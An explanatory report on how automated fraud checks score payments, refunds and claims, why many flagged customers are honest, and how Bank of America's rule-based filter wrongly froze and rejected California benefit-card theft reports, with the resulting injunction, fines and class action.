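# Contesting automated fraud judgments: returns, insurance claims, payments and shared blacklists

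## How automated fraud checks work and what contesting one involves

Automated fraud detection uses software to estimate whether a payment, refund request, insurance claim or new account is an attempt to cheat. Banks, card networks, shops, insurers and online marketplaces rely on it. The software compares each case with earlier ones and marks (or "flags") some as suspect. The firm then delays, refuses or investigates the flagged cases. Most customers never notice these checks. An honest customer flagged by mistake may lose a refund, an insurance payout or access to a bank account, and may get no explanation. Contestability is that customer's practical ability to learn of the decision, respond to it and have it reversed.

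### Why firms screen for fraud

Consumers in the United States filed 3 million fraud reports with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025. They reported losing $15.9 billion, compared with more than $12 billion in 2024. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to a December 2025 announcement by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank.

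The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reports that criminals stole £1.28 billion in 2025 across 4.06 million cases. Each case is one card or account, so one victim may have several cases. The banks stopped a further £1.68 billion of unauthorised payments, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take that way. The prevented sum is harder to check than the stolen sum because nobody lost the money.

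Shops are also sometimes cheated by their own customers. The Merchant Risk Council, an association of online merchants, surveyed 634 fraud professionals for its *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026). About 41% had seen abuse of refunds or shop policies in the past year, more than had seen any other type of fraud. The most common form was a false claim that goods had never arrived. A shop that paid every such claim without checking it would probably receive more of them.

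### One payment, step by step

Suppose a customer on holiday orders a pair of headphones online, using a familiar card but a new phone. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, describe how the payments company Ant International checks card payments of this sort:

1. The system collects the details of the payment, such as the amount, and retrieves the past transactions of the user, the card and the device. It also looks up a stored summary of the user's connections to other users. Retrieving the histories takes 50 to 60 milliseconds.
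2. A trained model turns this material into a fraud score, a number estimating how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. This takes about 47 milliseconds on average.
3. Separate software combines the score with whatever fixed rules are in force and returns a decision.

The whole sequence has to finish within 250 milliseconds. The customer's new phone has no history, and fraudsters may also have used the hotel's network. Either fact could raise the score, although the customer has done nothing wrong.

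A firm refuses, delays or investigates only when a score passes a threshold. The threshold is a business choice. Ant sets its threshold through an "intervention budget", under which it acts on the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores, about 5,000 in every million, however much fraud there is that day.

The firm may then approve the payment, delay it while the customer enters a passcode or an employee looks at the order, or refuse it. The merchants in the Merchant Risk Council survey sent an average of 21% of orders to staff, who declined 18% of those. Merchants rejected 5.2% of all orders on suspicion of fraud. If the payment is refused, our customer may only have to go without the headphones, but a freeze on the whole account can also block their rent payment.

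The firm may also add the customer to a shared database of suspected fraudsters, which other member firms can see. An entry against a named person, called a marker, can lead a bank that has never dealt with that person to turn them away. Firms also exchange less formal intelligence. Members of UK Finance shared more than 929,000 records in 2025, which the trade body says saved £4.9 million.

### Fixed rules and learned models

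The older method is a fraud filter, a set of fixed rules that flags a case when it meets any one of them. Mastercard's *AI is helping banks save millions by transforming payment fraud prevention* describes typical rules that flag purchases above a certain amount or deny transactions from unusual locations. Bank of America used a filter of this type on benefit cards. A firm using a filter can say exactly which rule a customer triggered, but a rule about unusual locations also catches legitimate customers who are on holiday. *Enhancing Customer Contact Efficiency with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a bank that still depended heavily on rules from outside organisations, such as the analytics company FICO, and often flagged legitimate transactions as a result.

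A learned model has no such list. Developers give it past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until it can reproduce those outcomes. The most common type in fraud work is the gradient-boosted tree, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. There may be no short answer to why such a model flagged someone, because the result is the combined effect of hundreds of small adjustments.

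In practice, firms combine the two. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a study from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes rules and boosted trees as the usual first screen. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) surveyed 352 financial firms for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) and found that 57% were piloting or using AI for fraud detection. About three quarters used classical machine learning, which includes boosted trees, for some purpose.

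In 2025 and 2026 firms were also developing and using two newer kinds of system. One is the payment foundation model, which developers first train on a huge store of raw transactions and then adapt to particular jobs. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on business lending, describes one called PRAGMA, trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. *TREASURE* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model at the card network Visa improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over the systems then in use. Ant's model is also of this type. In a large live trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, the company compared how well rival models ranked payments. The top 0.5% of the new model's scores captured 29.79% of the fraud, about four times the 7.39% captured by a boosted-tree model, but 70% of the fraud still lay outside the flagged group.

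The other new tool is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots. In the Merchant Risk Council survey, about 53% of merchants said they used generative AI against fraud. In the Coinbase design, the first screen passes ambiguous payments to a language model, which reads the user's recent activity and rates the new payment from 1 to 5. A payment rated 4 or 5 is normally blocked, but a small set of tested rules can overturn borderline ratings in either direction.

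Tan and colleagues tried this on 16,140 past transactions, about 5% of them fraudulent. Their best version caught 12 percentage points more of the fraud than a fixed boosted-tree model, and blocked 6.1% of payments compared with the fixed model's 5%. Another method, in which the language model kept free-text notes on its past mistakes, blocked 15% to 41% of payments, depending on the version. Most of those blocked payments were honest, since only about 5% of all the transactions were fraudulent.

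Many shops do not build these systems themselves. Among large merchants outside the Merchant Risk Council, 67% used or planned to use a vendor's "closed box" product, which does not let the shop see the score. Staff at such a shop may be unable to explain a refusal.

### Why most flagged customers can be honest

A false positive is an honest customer or transaction that the system flags as fraudulent. The proportion of flagged cases that are false positives depends on the system's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are fraudulent.

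Take a retailer that handles 1,000,000 returns, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 2% of the honest returns.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent returns | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest returns | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All returns | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

The system flags 27,800 returns, and 19,800 of those, about 71%, are honest. This surprises people, because a system that lets 98% of honest customers through sounds reliable. But there are 99 honest returns for every fraudulent one, so a small error rate among the honest outweighs a high success rate among the fraudsters. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of fraud caught and *f* the share of honest cases wrongly flagged, then:

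honest share of those flagged = *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]

With the same accuracy, the honest share of flagged cases falls to 32% at a base rate of 5% and rises to 96% at a base rate of 0.1%. The base rate can be lower still for payments. The EBA put fraud at around 0.002% of the total value of transactions in 2024. If fraud made up the same share of the number of transactions, a system with the retailer's error rates would flag about 1,250 honest payments for every fraud it caught. Payment firms cannot work with a 2% error rate, which is one reason they intervene in so few payments.

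Moving the threshold changes who bears the mistakes. The middle row of the next table repeats the retailer's figures. In the other rows, which are invented for illustration, the lower threshold catches 90% of the fraud and flags 5% of honest returns, and the higher one catches 50% and flags 0.3%.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest returns flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
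|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
| Original | 8,000 | 2,000 | 19,800 | 71% |
| Higher | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,970 | 37% |

No threshold both catches every fraud and clears every honest customer. Moving from the original threshold to the lower one stops another 1,000 frauds but flags another 29,700 honest customers. Moving from the original to the higher one spares 16,830 honest customers but lets another 3,000 frauds through.

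Measured systems show the same trade-off at lower error rates. Bourla (2026), in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, tested a model on 118,108 real online card payments, of which 4,064 were fraudulent. It wrongly flagged 190 of the 114,044 honest payments, or 0.167%, about a twelfth of the retailer's rate. Only one in seven flagged payments was honest. But the model caught only 1,141 of the fraudulent payments, or 28%. Raising the threshold reduced the number of honest payments flagged to 11 and the number of frauds caught to 230.

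The ratio is favourable partly because 3.4% of the payments in the data were fraudulent. If the same error rates applied to the retailer's million returns, with 1% fraud, the check would flag roughly 2,800 fraudulent returns and 1,650 honest ones, and 37% of the flagged customers would be honest.

Ant's tests suggest a much worse ratio. On payments at one global marketplace, Han and colleagues measured an average precision of about 0.5% for a version of their model trained on a quarter of the available labels. Average precision summarises how many of the payments ranked riskiest were fraudulent. At that level, confirmed frauds can have made up only a small minority of the 0.5% of payments ranked riskiest. The version in live use may do better.

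The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs. Bourla counted one wrongly declined payment as equal to 13 missed frauds, because an insulted customer takes years of future purchases elsewhere. Under that weighting, flagging payments is worthwhile only if more than 13 in 14 of those flagged are fraudulent. The lower threshold had a total cost of 5,393, which was worse than the 4,064 for flagging nothing. The higher threshold was slightly better than flagging nothing, at 3,977. The calculation gives every fraud the same weight regardless of the sum stolen, so a firm facing large thefts would reach a different answer. It also counts a wrongly declined customer only as lost business for the firm, and leaves out harm to the customer, such as being unable to pay the rent.

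### Why firms do not see their own mistakes

The retailer's table requires knowing which returns were honest, and usually nobody knows. When a firm lets a payment through, it tends to learn later whether the payment was fraudulent, because a cardholder who did not make the purchase complains. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) puts the wait at days to weeks. When the firm blocks a payment, the customer can complain only about the block. The customer buys the headphones somewhere else, and the firm's records show a suspected fraud.

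A fraud model learns from labels, the recorded answers that mark past cases as fraud or honest. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) describe the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. They argue that standard statistical corrections for skewed samples often cannot deal with this problem.

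Recording every flagged return as fraud can greatly distort a firm's figures. Suppose the retailer does this with all 27,800 flagged returns and later discovers the 2,000 frauds it missed. Its books now show 29,800 frauds when there were really 10,000. The system appears to catch 93% of fraud with no false positives, because the 19,800 customers it wrongly flagged are counted as frauds it caught.

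If the firm then trains its next model on those records, the model learns to classify people like the wrongly refused customers as fraudsters. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) reports an experiment that imitated this by labelling false positives as fraud in the training data. The operator believed the system wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases, but the true rate in use was much higher.

Labels can be wrong for other reasons. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) points out that fraudsters abandon accounts while testing what gets past a model, leaving accounts that look fraudulent but were never used for fraud. Some fraudsters may do this deliberately to spoil the data.

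Some firms don't treat a refusal as proof of fraud. At Coinbase, Tan and colleagues drew their corrections only from payments that had gone through, and used payments rated just below the blocking level as a stand-in for the blocked ones. A more direct method is to approve a small random share of transactions as a control group, whatever their scores, and see which turn out to be fraudulent. This gives an unbiased measurement, but the firm has to knowingly let some fraud succeed. Ant's summer trial was similar in that the competing models scored payments for eight weeks without intervening. Appeals can also reveal errors if refused customers have a way to file them.

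Most merchants have only an estimate of their false positives. In the Merchant Risk Council survey, 65% put them at between 2% and 10% of orders. This is hard to interpret because merchants rejected an average of 5.2% of orders in total. If a shop rejected 5.2% of its orders and wrongly refused 5%, almost everyone it turned away would be an honest customer. Either some merchants are in that position, or they are guessing, or they are calculating the percentage in different ways.

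### Notice, explanation, human review and remedy

To contest a fraud decision, a customer needs several different things from the firm, and firms sometimes offer one as a substitute for the others.

Notice means the customer learns that the firm has decided against them because it suspects fraud. A message such as "payment could not be completed" does not give notice, because the customer will reasonably assume a technical fault and try again, which may look even more suspicious. Many people do not know there is a fraud check to ask about. Many of the card-fraud victims surveyed for *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) seemed unaware that banks already analyse customers' behaviour, and many wanted their bank to tell them when it saw something unusual.

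An explanation gives the customer reasons specific enough to answer. A customer on holiday who is told "The order came from a new phone in a country where you have not used this card" can send a boarding pass to show they were travelling. "We noticed unusual activity" is too vague to answer in this way. Even with an accurate explanation, the customer may still be unable to contest the decision if there is nobody to send the evidence to.

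Human review is reconsideration by a person who has the evidence and the authority to change the outcome. A call-centre employee who can only read the decision aloud does not provide it, and neither does a fraud analyst who sees the same score as the software and never hears from the customer. Most of the 21% of orders that merchants screen by hand do not get human review in this sense, because a person looks at them before the refusal and without the customer's account. The distinction matters legally because data protection law has special provisions for solely automated decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects that a firm makes without meaningful human involvement.

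Remedy is what the firm does to put the error right. For the headphones, letting the payment through may be enough. After a freeze, the customer may also need compensation for bounced bills. If the firm has reported the customer, a full remedy includes removing the marker from the shared database and telling the firms that have already acted on it. The training label also needs correcting, or the same customer may fail the next check because they failed the last one. In some disputes, the bank provides an early partial remedy called provisional credit, which is money it returns while it is still investigating.

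A customer may get any combination of these. For example, a bank may unfreeze an account without explaining the freeze or admitting it was a mistake, while a shop may send a careful letter of reasons but refuse to reconsider.

### The case for speed and secrecy

Firms have good reasons to decide quickly. The shopper is waiting, and money that reaches a thief is hard to recover. Attacks also come in bursts. In one week of the Coinbase data, one coordinated attack accounted for 206 of 235 confirmed frauds, and boosted-tree models trained before the attack missed much of it. Bourla simulated ten institutions facing fraud rings, groups of thieves who reuse one device across many stolen cards. The institutions confirmed each fraud a day after it happened. About 78% of the rings' payments took place before any institution had confirmed the ring, so a firm that waited for proof would pay out on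 most of them.

Careful review also costs money. Merchants told the Merchant Risk Council that resolving a dispute over suspected cheating by a customer costs $82 on average, more than many orders are worth.

The argument for keeping fraud checks secret is that fraudsters test the rules and adapt to them. If a shop announced that it checks refund claims above £50, fraudsters would soon claim £49 instead. Coinbase's researchers withheld the cut-off they used to define high-value fraud, citing company disclosure policy. Han and colleagues left out the detailed design of Ant's model, citing competitive and safety considerations. Only the safety considerations relate to fraud, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason contributed to the decision to withhold the design.

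Secrecy is easiest to justify for exact thresholds and the list of signals a model uses. The need for secrecy is a weak reason not to notify people of a decision, because a thief whose payment fails already knows it failed, and the person who remains unaware is more likely to be an honest customer. People disagree about how much giving a specific reason would help a fraudster.

The need for speed supports stopping a payment within a quarter of a second based on a score, but a freeze that lasts weeks needs another justification, because by then the firm has had time to ask the customer and look at the documents.

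## Bank of America's frozen benefit cards

In late 2020 and early 2021, Bank of America froze the accounts of tens of thousands of unemployed Californians after they reported that someone had stolen their benefits. Some lost access to their money for months. The bank relied on a three-rule fraud filter, and no employee investigated the reports before the bank rejected them. Two federal regulators later fined the bank, and in August 2026 a federal judge sent a class action on behalf of more than 100,000 cardholders to trial.

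### The cards and the fraud

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) pays the state's unemployment benefits. In 2020 most recipients got the money on a prepaid debit card from Bank of America, which had similar contracts with 11 other states. The bank issued more than 8.2 million cards in California at the height of the pandemic, according to Law360's *BofA Must Work Out Relief For Frozen Benefits Recipients*. The state did not pay for the service. The bank earned transaction fees and other income from the cards, as American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims* explains.

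The cards had a magnetic stripe but no chip, which made them easier to copy. Bank of America had put chips in its ordinary debit cards since 2014 but didn't add them to the benefit cards until July 2021. These dates come from the *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2025), the fullest public account of the case.

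Some criminals applied for benefits in other people's names and received real cards. Others copied the cards of genuine recipients and emptied their accounts at cash machines. The bank says many impostors also spent the money on their cards, reported the spending as theft and collected a refund. ABC7 News, a television station in the San Francisco Bay Area, described this as "double-dipping". These impostors and genuine victims would both ring the bank and deny making a withdrawal, so the bank had to find a way to tell them apart.

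### What a bank must do when a customer reports a theft

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a federal law on electronic payments from consumer accounts, already prescribed a procedure for these calls. Together with Regulation E, the detailed rules that implement it, the Act works as follows:

1. The customer reports the transaction, by phone or in writing, within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it.
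2. The bank has ten business days to investigate, reach a decision and tell the customer the result.
3. If it needs longer, it may take up to 45 calendar days, provided it returns the disputed sum within the first ten business days. The customer can spend this provisional credit while the investigation continues. The limit is 90 days for some transactions, such as purchases in shops, but the longer limit for shop purchases does not cover withdrawals from cash machines.
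4. If the bank finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. If it finds none, it must send an explanation of its findings within three business days.

The bank must investigate reasonably and in good faith, and must at least review its own records. It also has the burden of proving that the customer authorised the withdrawal.

A customer can recover three times the actual loss (treble damages) if the bank failed to pay provisional credit on time and either did not investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for its decision. The customer can also recover treble damages if the bank knowingly reached a conclusion that the evidence could not reasonably support.

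Provisional credit protects honest customers while they wait, but the Act allows some risk that a dishonest customer could withdraw the money before the bank can take it back.

### Three indicators replace the investigation

Until late September 2020, Bank of America investigated individual reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, describes some of the steps in its *Consent Order* (2022). Bank staff could compare the location of a withdrawal with the customer's home or usual transactions, look at footage from the bank's own cash machines, and contact the customer for more information. The cardholders who later sued the bank do not dispute that the old procedure met the Act's requirements for an investigation.

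Kuang Ting Chong used that procedure in July 2020. He reported a $1,000 withdrawal, about twice his normal amount, in a city where he did not usually use his card. The bank gave him provisional credit ten days later. On 2 September it wrote that it had finished investigating and that the refund was permanent.

Reports of theft rose sharply over the summer. On 28 September the bank began running them through new software, the Claim Fraud Filter, in all 12 states. The filter had three rules, or "indicators". If a report met any one of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred and did not investigate further.

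Indicator 1 covered transactions made with a PIN, and reports of unauthorised cash-machine withdrawals met it automatically. The class action concerns only Indicator 1. The public version of the certification order blacks out the description of Indicator 2.

The filter applied fixed rules. It did not use a learned model or calculate a fraud score from a customer's history. Indicator 1 depended on little more than the type of transaction. Alex Yuan, for example, was in San Jose when someone withdrew $1,800 from his account at two machines more than 300 miles away, but the distance did not affect the result.

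The bank may have reasoned that a withdrawal with the correct PIN usually comes from the cardholder. But a thief who copies a card's magnetic stripe can also film the customer typing the PIN, and then make the sort of withdrawal that Indicator 1 covered.

In the retailer example in the previous section, the system flagged 80% of the fraudulent returns and 2% of the honest ones. For cash-machine reports, Indicator 1 flagged every report, honest or fraudulent. It therefore did not separate victims from impostors, and the share of honest reports was the same among those rejected as among all reports of cash-machine theft.

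The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would reject some valid reports. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that deciding which accounts were fraudulent would require "a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". It kept rejecting reports based solely on the filter's results until 8 June 2021. By then, according to the CFPB, it had wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports nationwide.

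### Candace Koole's claim

Candace Koole had received benefits on one of the cards since April 2020. On 30 December a shop declined the card when she tried to buy groceries. She then found $8.37 in the account, which had held more than $9,000 a week earlier. Someone had withdrawn $8,760, taking $1,000 a day for eight days and then another $760.

Koole immediately contacted the bank to report fraud on her account, and it froze the account later that day. In a reply dated 31 December, the bank closed her claim because it believed that "the account or the claim" had been "the subject of fraud or suspicious activity", wording that also covered the fraud she had reported.

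The bank sent the same form letter to everyone whose cash-machine report the filter rejected. The letter told customers they could send evidence, request any documents behind the decision and ask the bank to reopen the claim, but it didn't give a reason they could respond to. If the bank had told Koole that it was rejecting every report of a PIN withdrawal, she would have known that the decision wasn't specific to her.

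The freeze lasted 77 days, during which Koole could not use any money still in the account and the bank would not accept new benefit payments into it. On 18 March 2021 the bank changed the freeze to a "block", which still kept her out of the account until 5 April. It refunded the $8,760 on 6 April, 96 days after her report and five days after lawyers filed a complaint consolidating several lawsuits against the bank. The bank told her it had "completed an additional review".

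Eight other named plaintiffs gave similar accounts, which the Southern District of California court set out in its order:

| Cardholder | Sum disputed | Length of freeze | Time from report to lasting refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang Ting Chong | $1,000 | 6 days | 143 days |
| Candace Koole | $8,760 | 77 days | 96 days |
| Lindsay McClure | $1,003 | 55 days | 57 days |
| Azuri Moon | $1,800 | 91 days | 164 days |
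| Stephanie Moore | $1,482 | 6 days | 144 days |
| Roland Oosthuizen | $5,000 | None described | 120 days |
| Vanessa Rivera | $800 | 41 days | 140 days |
| J. Michael Willrich | $5,084 | None described | 75 days |
| Alex Yuan, first report | $1,800 | 6 days | About 60 days |
| Alex Yuan, second report | $900 | 28 days | 56 days |

Lawyers chose these nine people to represent the others, so their cases may be worse than average. All nine eventually got their money back, in several cases very soon after a lawsuit. McClure and Oosthuizen both sued on 26 January 2021, and the bank's letters announcing their refunds are dated the next day.

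Oosthuizen had already tried the option the form letter offered. In November he sent the bank a fax with information about his police report and documents showing he was at work during some of the withdrawals. He also asked what the bank's investigation had found but got no answer. Willrich got up before dawn to reach the claims department and ask for reconsideration. An employee told him that baseless denials were a known issue and that no human had ever looked at his claim.

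The bank reviewed Yuan's first report and refunded him in November 2020. Nine days later, he followed up on a new theft. The bank rejected that report within one business day and froze his account in December. Indicator 1 did not factor in the bank's earlier decision in his favour.

### Refunds that the bank took back

The bank also applied the filter to reports it had already investigated and paid. In California, it reversed permanent refunds on more than 11,000 reports from April to September 2020. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for customers who asked.

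Chong was one of the people affected. On 4 October 2020, a month after telling him his refund was permanent, the bank took back the $1,000 and left his account overdrawn. His benefits kept arriving, but the bank used them to pay off the negative balance. He called the bank at least seven times between late September and mid-November. He sued in November, and in December the bank wrote that it had reviewed the claim again and returned the money.

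The bank had used a fixed rule to overturn the results of its own completed investigations into these 11,000 reports. The CFPB classed these reversals as abusive because customers could do nothing to protect themselves.

### The way out of a freeze

Customers had to dispute rejections mostly by phone. The bank did not accept theft reports from benefit recipients online or in its branches. Callers had to get through to its main call centre for prepaid cards before staff there could transfer them to the claims division. Callers nationwide waited an average of nearly two hours for that division in May and June 2020, and more than an hour from September to the start of December. The division had fewer than 300 agents for the whole country through September and closed on Sundays, although the bank promised on its website to help with investigating transactions at any hour.

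Many customers did not know at first that their accounts were frozen. The rejection letter did not mention the freeze. From December 2020 the bank sent a separate letter several days after freezing an account, and in some cases it sent nothing. McClure found out when a drive-through restaurant declined her card on 20 December, but the bank's letter about the freeze was dated 1 February.

Staff at the bank generally could not lift a freeze. Until March 2021 they sent Californian customers to EDD, the state agency, to prove their identity again. The bank says it believed the agency was better placed to check identities. But in July 2020 EDD had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, nearly 4,800 per employee, and in August it answered and resolved only 1% of calls. Bank of America had met EDD dozens of times that summer but did not tell the agency about the filter or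 the freezes before introducing them.

A customer could avoid the EDD requirement only if a complaint of hardship reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Publicity also helped with refunds. Diane Davis of San Leandro lost $7,000 to dozens of charges that appeared to come from Africa, and received a letter closing her claim. The bank refunded her after ABC7 News contacted it about her case.

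On 18 March 2021 the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts, and customers could lift a block by proving their identity directly to the bank. The change came nearly six months after the first freezes. By then some customers had missed phone and utility payments, and the CFPB also found cases of eviction, foreclosure and car repossession.

### A court-ordered appeal process

Jennifer Yick, a benefits recipient, sued the bank in San Francisco in January 2021, and the court combined eight similar cases with hers. In April the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court decides the case. Their *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) proposed creating a special claim form and publicizing it widely. Judge Vince Chhabria granted an injunction in May but told the two sides to work out its terms together.

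They agreed on the text that became the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (2021), which Chhabria called an improvement on the plaintiffs' version. Its 12 paragraphs amount to an appeal process for people whom the filter had rejected:

| Paragraph | What the bank had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stop considering the filter's results when investigating or deciding reports of theft, within seven days. |
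| 2 | Investigate before denying a report or refusing credit, and send a written explanation of the findings. |
| 3 | Stop treating the filter's results as a basis for freezing accounts. |
| 4 | Reopen reports it had rejected on the filter alone and had not since paid or investigated. Begin after ten days and finish reopening them within another 30. Write repeatedly to customers who still had to prove their identity. |
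| 5 | Decide the reopened reports of customers who had proved their identity within 45 days, and pay provisional credit if ten business days passed without a decision. |
| 6 | Reopen any other report closed or denied since 1 January 2020 if the customer asked. |
| 7 | Tell customers why it had blocked their account, how to lift the block, what would happen if they did nothing, and that they could ask EDD for future benefits by cheque. |
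| 8 | Open a direct phone line for reporting theft within 20 days, and staff it around the clock within 60. |
| 9 | Open a second line, available at all hours, with staff trained to check identities and resolve challenges to blocks. |
| 10 | Employ enough staff to keep the average wait to five minutes or less, 90% of the time. Tell callers who could not prove their identity by phone that they could do so at a branch. |
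| 11 | Notify all class members of their rights under the first seven paragraphs within ten business days. |
| 12 | Paragraphs 2 and 4 did not apply to accounts that EDD had disqualified or asked the bank to freeze. They also did not apply where the bank had acted on legal process, police information or a separate investigation of the individual. |

The bank had objected that reopening claims would "put staggering amounts of money back into the hands of criminals", who could withdraw provisional credit before the bank finished investigating. Paragraph 4 addressed much of this risk by requiring customers to prove their identity first. The bank had to write to an unverified customer within ten days of reopening the claim, and then at least weekly for five weeks. Each letter had to give the reason for the original denial and explain how to prove identity. Once the customer had done this, the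 deadlines for provisional credit and a decision began to run. If the customer did not prove their identity within 45 days of the first letter, the bank would deny the claim.

This identity check targeted people who had taken out cards in someone else's name. It would not catch a genuine recipient who lied about a withdrawal, so the bank still needed to investigate. A victim who had moved and missed the letters could also lose a valid claim, at least until they asked the bank to look again.

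The injunction left the bank to review its own decisions, with no outside appeal body, and left compensation for late fees and lost homes to the lawsuit. But it barred employees from considering the filter's result, even alongside other evidence. The restriction matters because a reviewer who sees that software has already marked a customer as suspect may accept that judgment.

The injunction remained in force until 1 June 2024, when it ended with the bank's EDD contract.

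### Fines and compensation

On 14 July 2022 the bank settled with the CFPB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It agreed to pay fines totalling $225 million, according to Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy (2026), one of the law firms suing the bank. The CFPB's share was $100 million. The fines were separate from any payments to customers. In the CFPB settlement the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, except facts establishing the regulator's jurisdiction.

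The CFPB ordered the bank to repay the disputed sums it had wrongly refused and to add a lump sum for the harm of going without the money. Customers with larger losses could then seek further compensation by sending evidence to an independent administrator for an individual review. The bank could not make anyone give up the right to sue in return for payment. Customers did not qualify if, for example, the state had decided they should never have received benefits.

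The regulator also barred the bank from rejecting theft reports or freezing unemployment benefit accounts "solely" because of an automated fraud filter. This was weaker than the Californian injunction because it let an employee use the filter's result as one piece of evidence. But it covered unemployment cards in every state, and the bank had to consider all the relevant information for each report. Californian customers also gained the right to prove their identity at a branch.

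Compensation took a long time. The bank's review under the settlements was still going on in October 2024, four years after the first freezes.

### How many of the rejected reports were honest

The share of the filter's rejected reports that were honest does not appear to be public. The CFPB counted 188,000 wrong rejections across all the states but did not publish the total number of rejections alongside that figure. It also left the bank to propose a method for identifying the affected customers. The Southern District court blacked out many of the bank's figures in its 2025 order. The lawyers who announced the court's 2026 ruling gave no error rate, and much of the evidence remains under seal.

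Bank of America received about 250,000 reports of fraud on its California benefit cards during the pandemic and rejected 150,000 of them, ABC7 News reported at the time of the injunction. About 27,000 customers appealed to the bank, which refunded about 15,000 of them, or 56%.

That percentage may not hold for the other 123,000. Impostors may have avoided appealing because it would draw attention to them, and honest people may have given up after hours on hold. If the bank judged every appeal correctly, the honest share of the 150,000 could be anywhere from 10%, if everyone who did not appeal was lying, to 92%, if none of them was. The figures may also include some rejections from before the filter. Still, the bank reversed more than half of the decisions that people challenged, which means it was making a lot of mistakes.

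### The bank's defence

Bank of America describes the period as "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history". There is good evidence that the problem was enormous. California's State Auditor estimated in January 2021 that fraudulent benefit claims had cost nearly $10.4 billion. The bank argues that no fraud strategy can be perfect and that it had to balance protecting legitimate customers against stopping criminals. It also points out that honest customers could have a claim reopened just by asking, and that thousands did.

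This would be a reasonable defence of a short pause while staff checked who was calling. It is a weaker defence of a 77-day freeze, or of a right of reconsideration that depended on an overloaded phone line. The Act has no exception for periods when fraud is common, and its provisional credit rules place the financial risk on the bank while a claim is unresolved.

In court, the bank has relied more on two other arguments. One is that, because of its repayments since the 2022 settlements, "all class members have been fully compensated for their claim amounts", as American Banker reported. The plaintiffs accept that nobody should receive the same money twice, but they want damages for the time people spent without it, and treble damages under the Act.

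The Southern District court sided with the plaintiffs in 2025, holding that any trebling comes before the bank's repayments are deducted. If a jury awarded Koole her $8,760 as actual damages and found that the Act's conditions for trebling were met, the total would be $26,280. The bank would still owe her $17,520 after deducting its refund.

The bank's other argument is that the classes include criminals who can't be reliably separated from legitimate cardholders, so further payments would reward some of the people who defrauded it. In 2025 the court rejected this as a reason to refuse a class action. The class definitions already exclude people whom the bank has identified as fraudsters, and the bank had three chances to find others, through customers' requests for reconsideration, the claims reopened under the injunction and the review that followed the settlements. The court saw no evidence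 that many undiscovered fraudulent claims remained. It also noted that the Act requires the bank to prove that a withdrawal was authorised, so cardholders do not have to prove their innocence first.

### The road to trial

The California cases moved to the federal court in San Diego in June 2021. In May 2023 a judge there permanently dismissed three of the 14 claims but let most of the rest of the case proceed (Atkins, 2023, *BofA Can't Ax MDL Over Calif. COVID Relief Fraud Issues*). In June 2025 Judge Gonzalo Curiel certified five classes, which allowed the named plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The classes cover people with rejected reports, reversed refunds, frozen accounts, long waits on the phone and cards without chips. According to the plaintiffs, about 104,300 people had reports rejected.

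Curiel accepted interest on the missing money as a way to measure losses across a whole class. He rejected a second method, which would have estimated each person's borrowing costs and late fees from those of a typical consumer, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that its assumptions held for the cardholders. The most serious effects of a freeze, such as an eviction, are hard to compensate through a class action because they differ so much between people.

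He also ordered the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, and a former chief operating officer to testify, and later refused to reconsider, according to Law360's *BofA Still Can't Block Exec Depositions In COVID Fraud MDL*. In October 2025 the bank asked him to decide much of the case in its favour without a trial, a motion listed in Law360's *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation*. It argued that it had no legal duty to put chips in the cards, because its contract with the state required only a magnetic-stripe standard, and that its executives' testimony contained no evidence of the malice needed for punitive damages.

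In June 2026 the bank asked Curiel to cancel the class certifications, saying that new evidence of continuing benefits fraud had made a class trial impossible (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*). The plaintiffs' lawyers did not mention the motion when they announced Curiel's next major decision, and there is no public report of a ruling on it.

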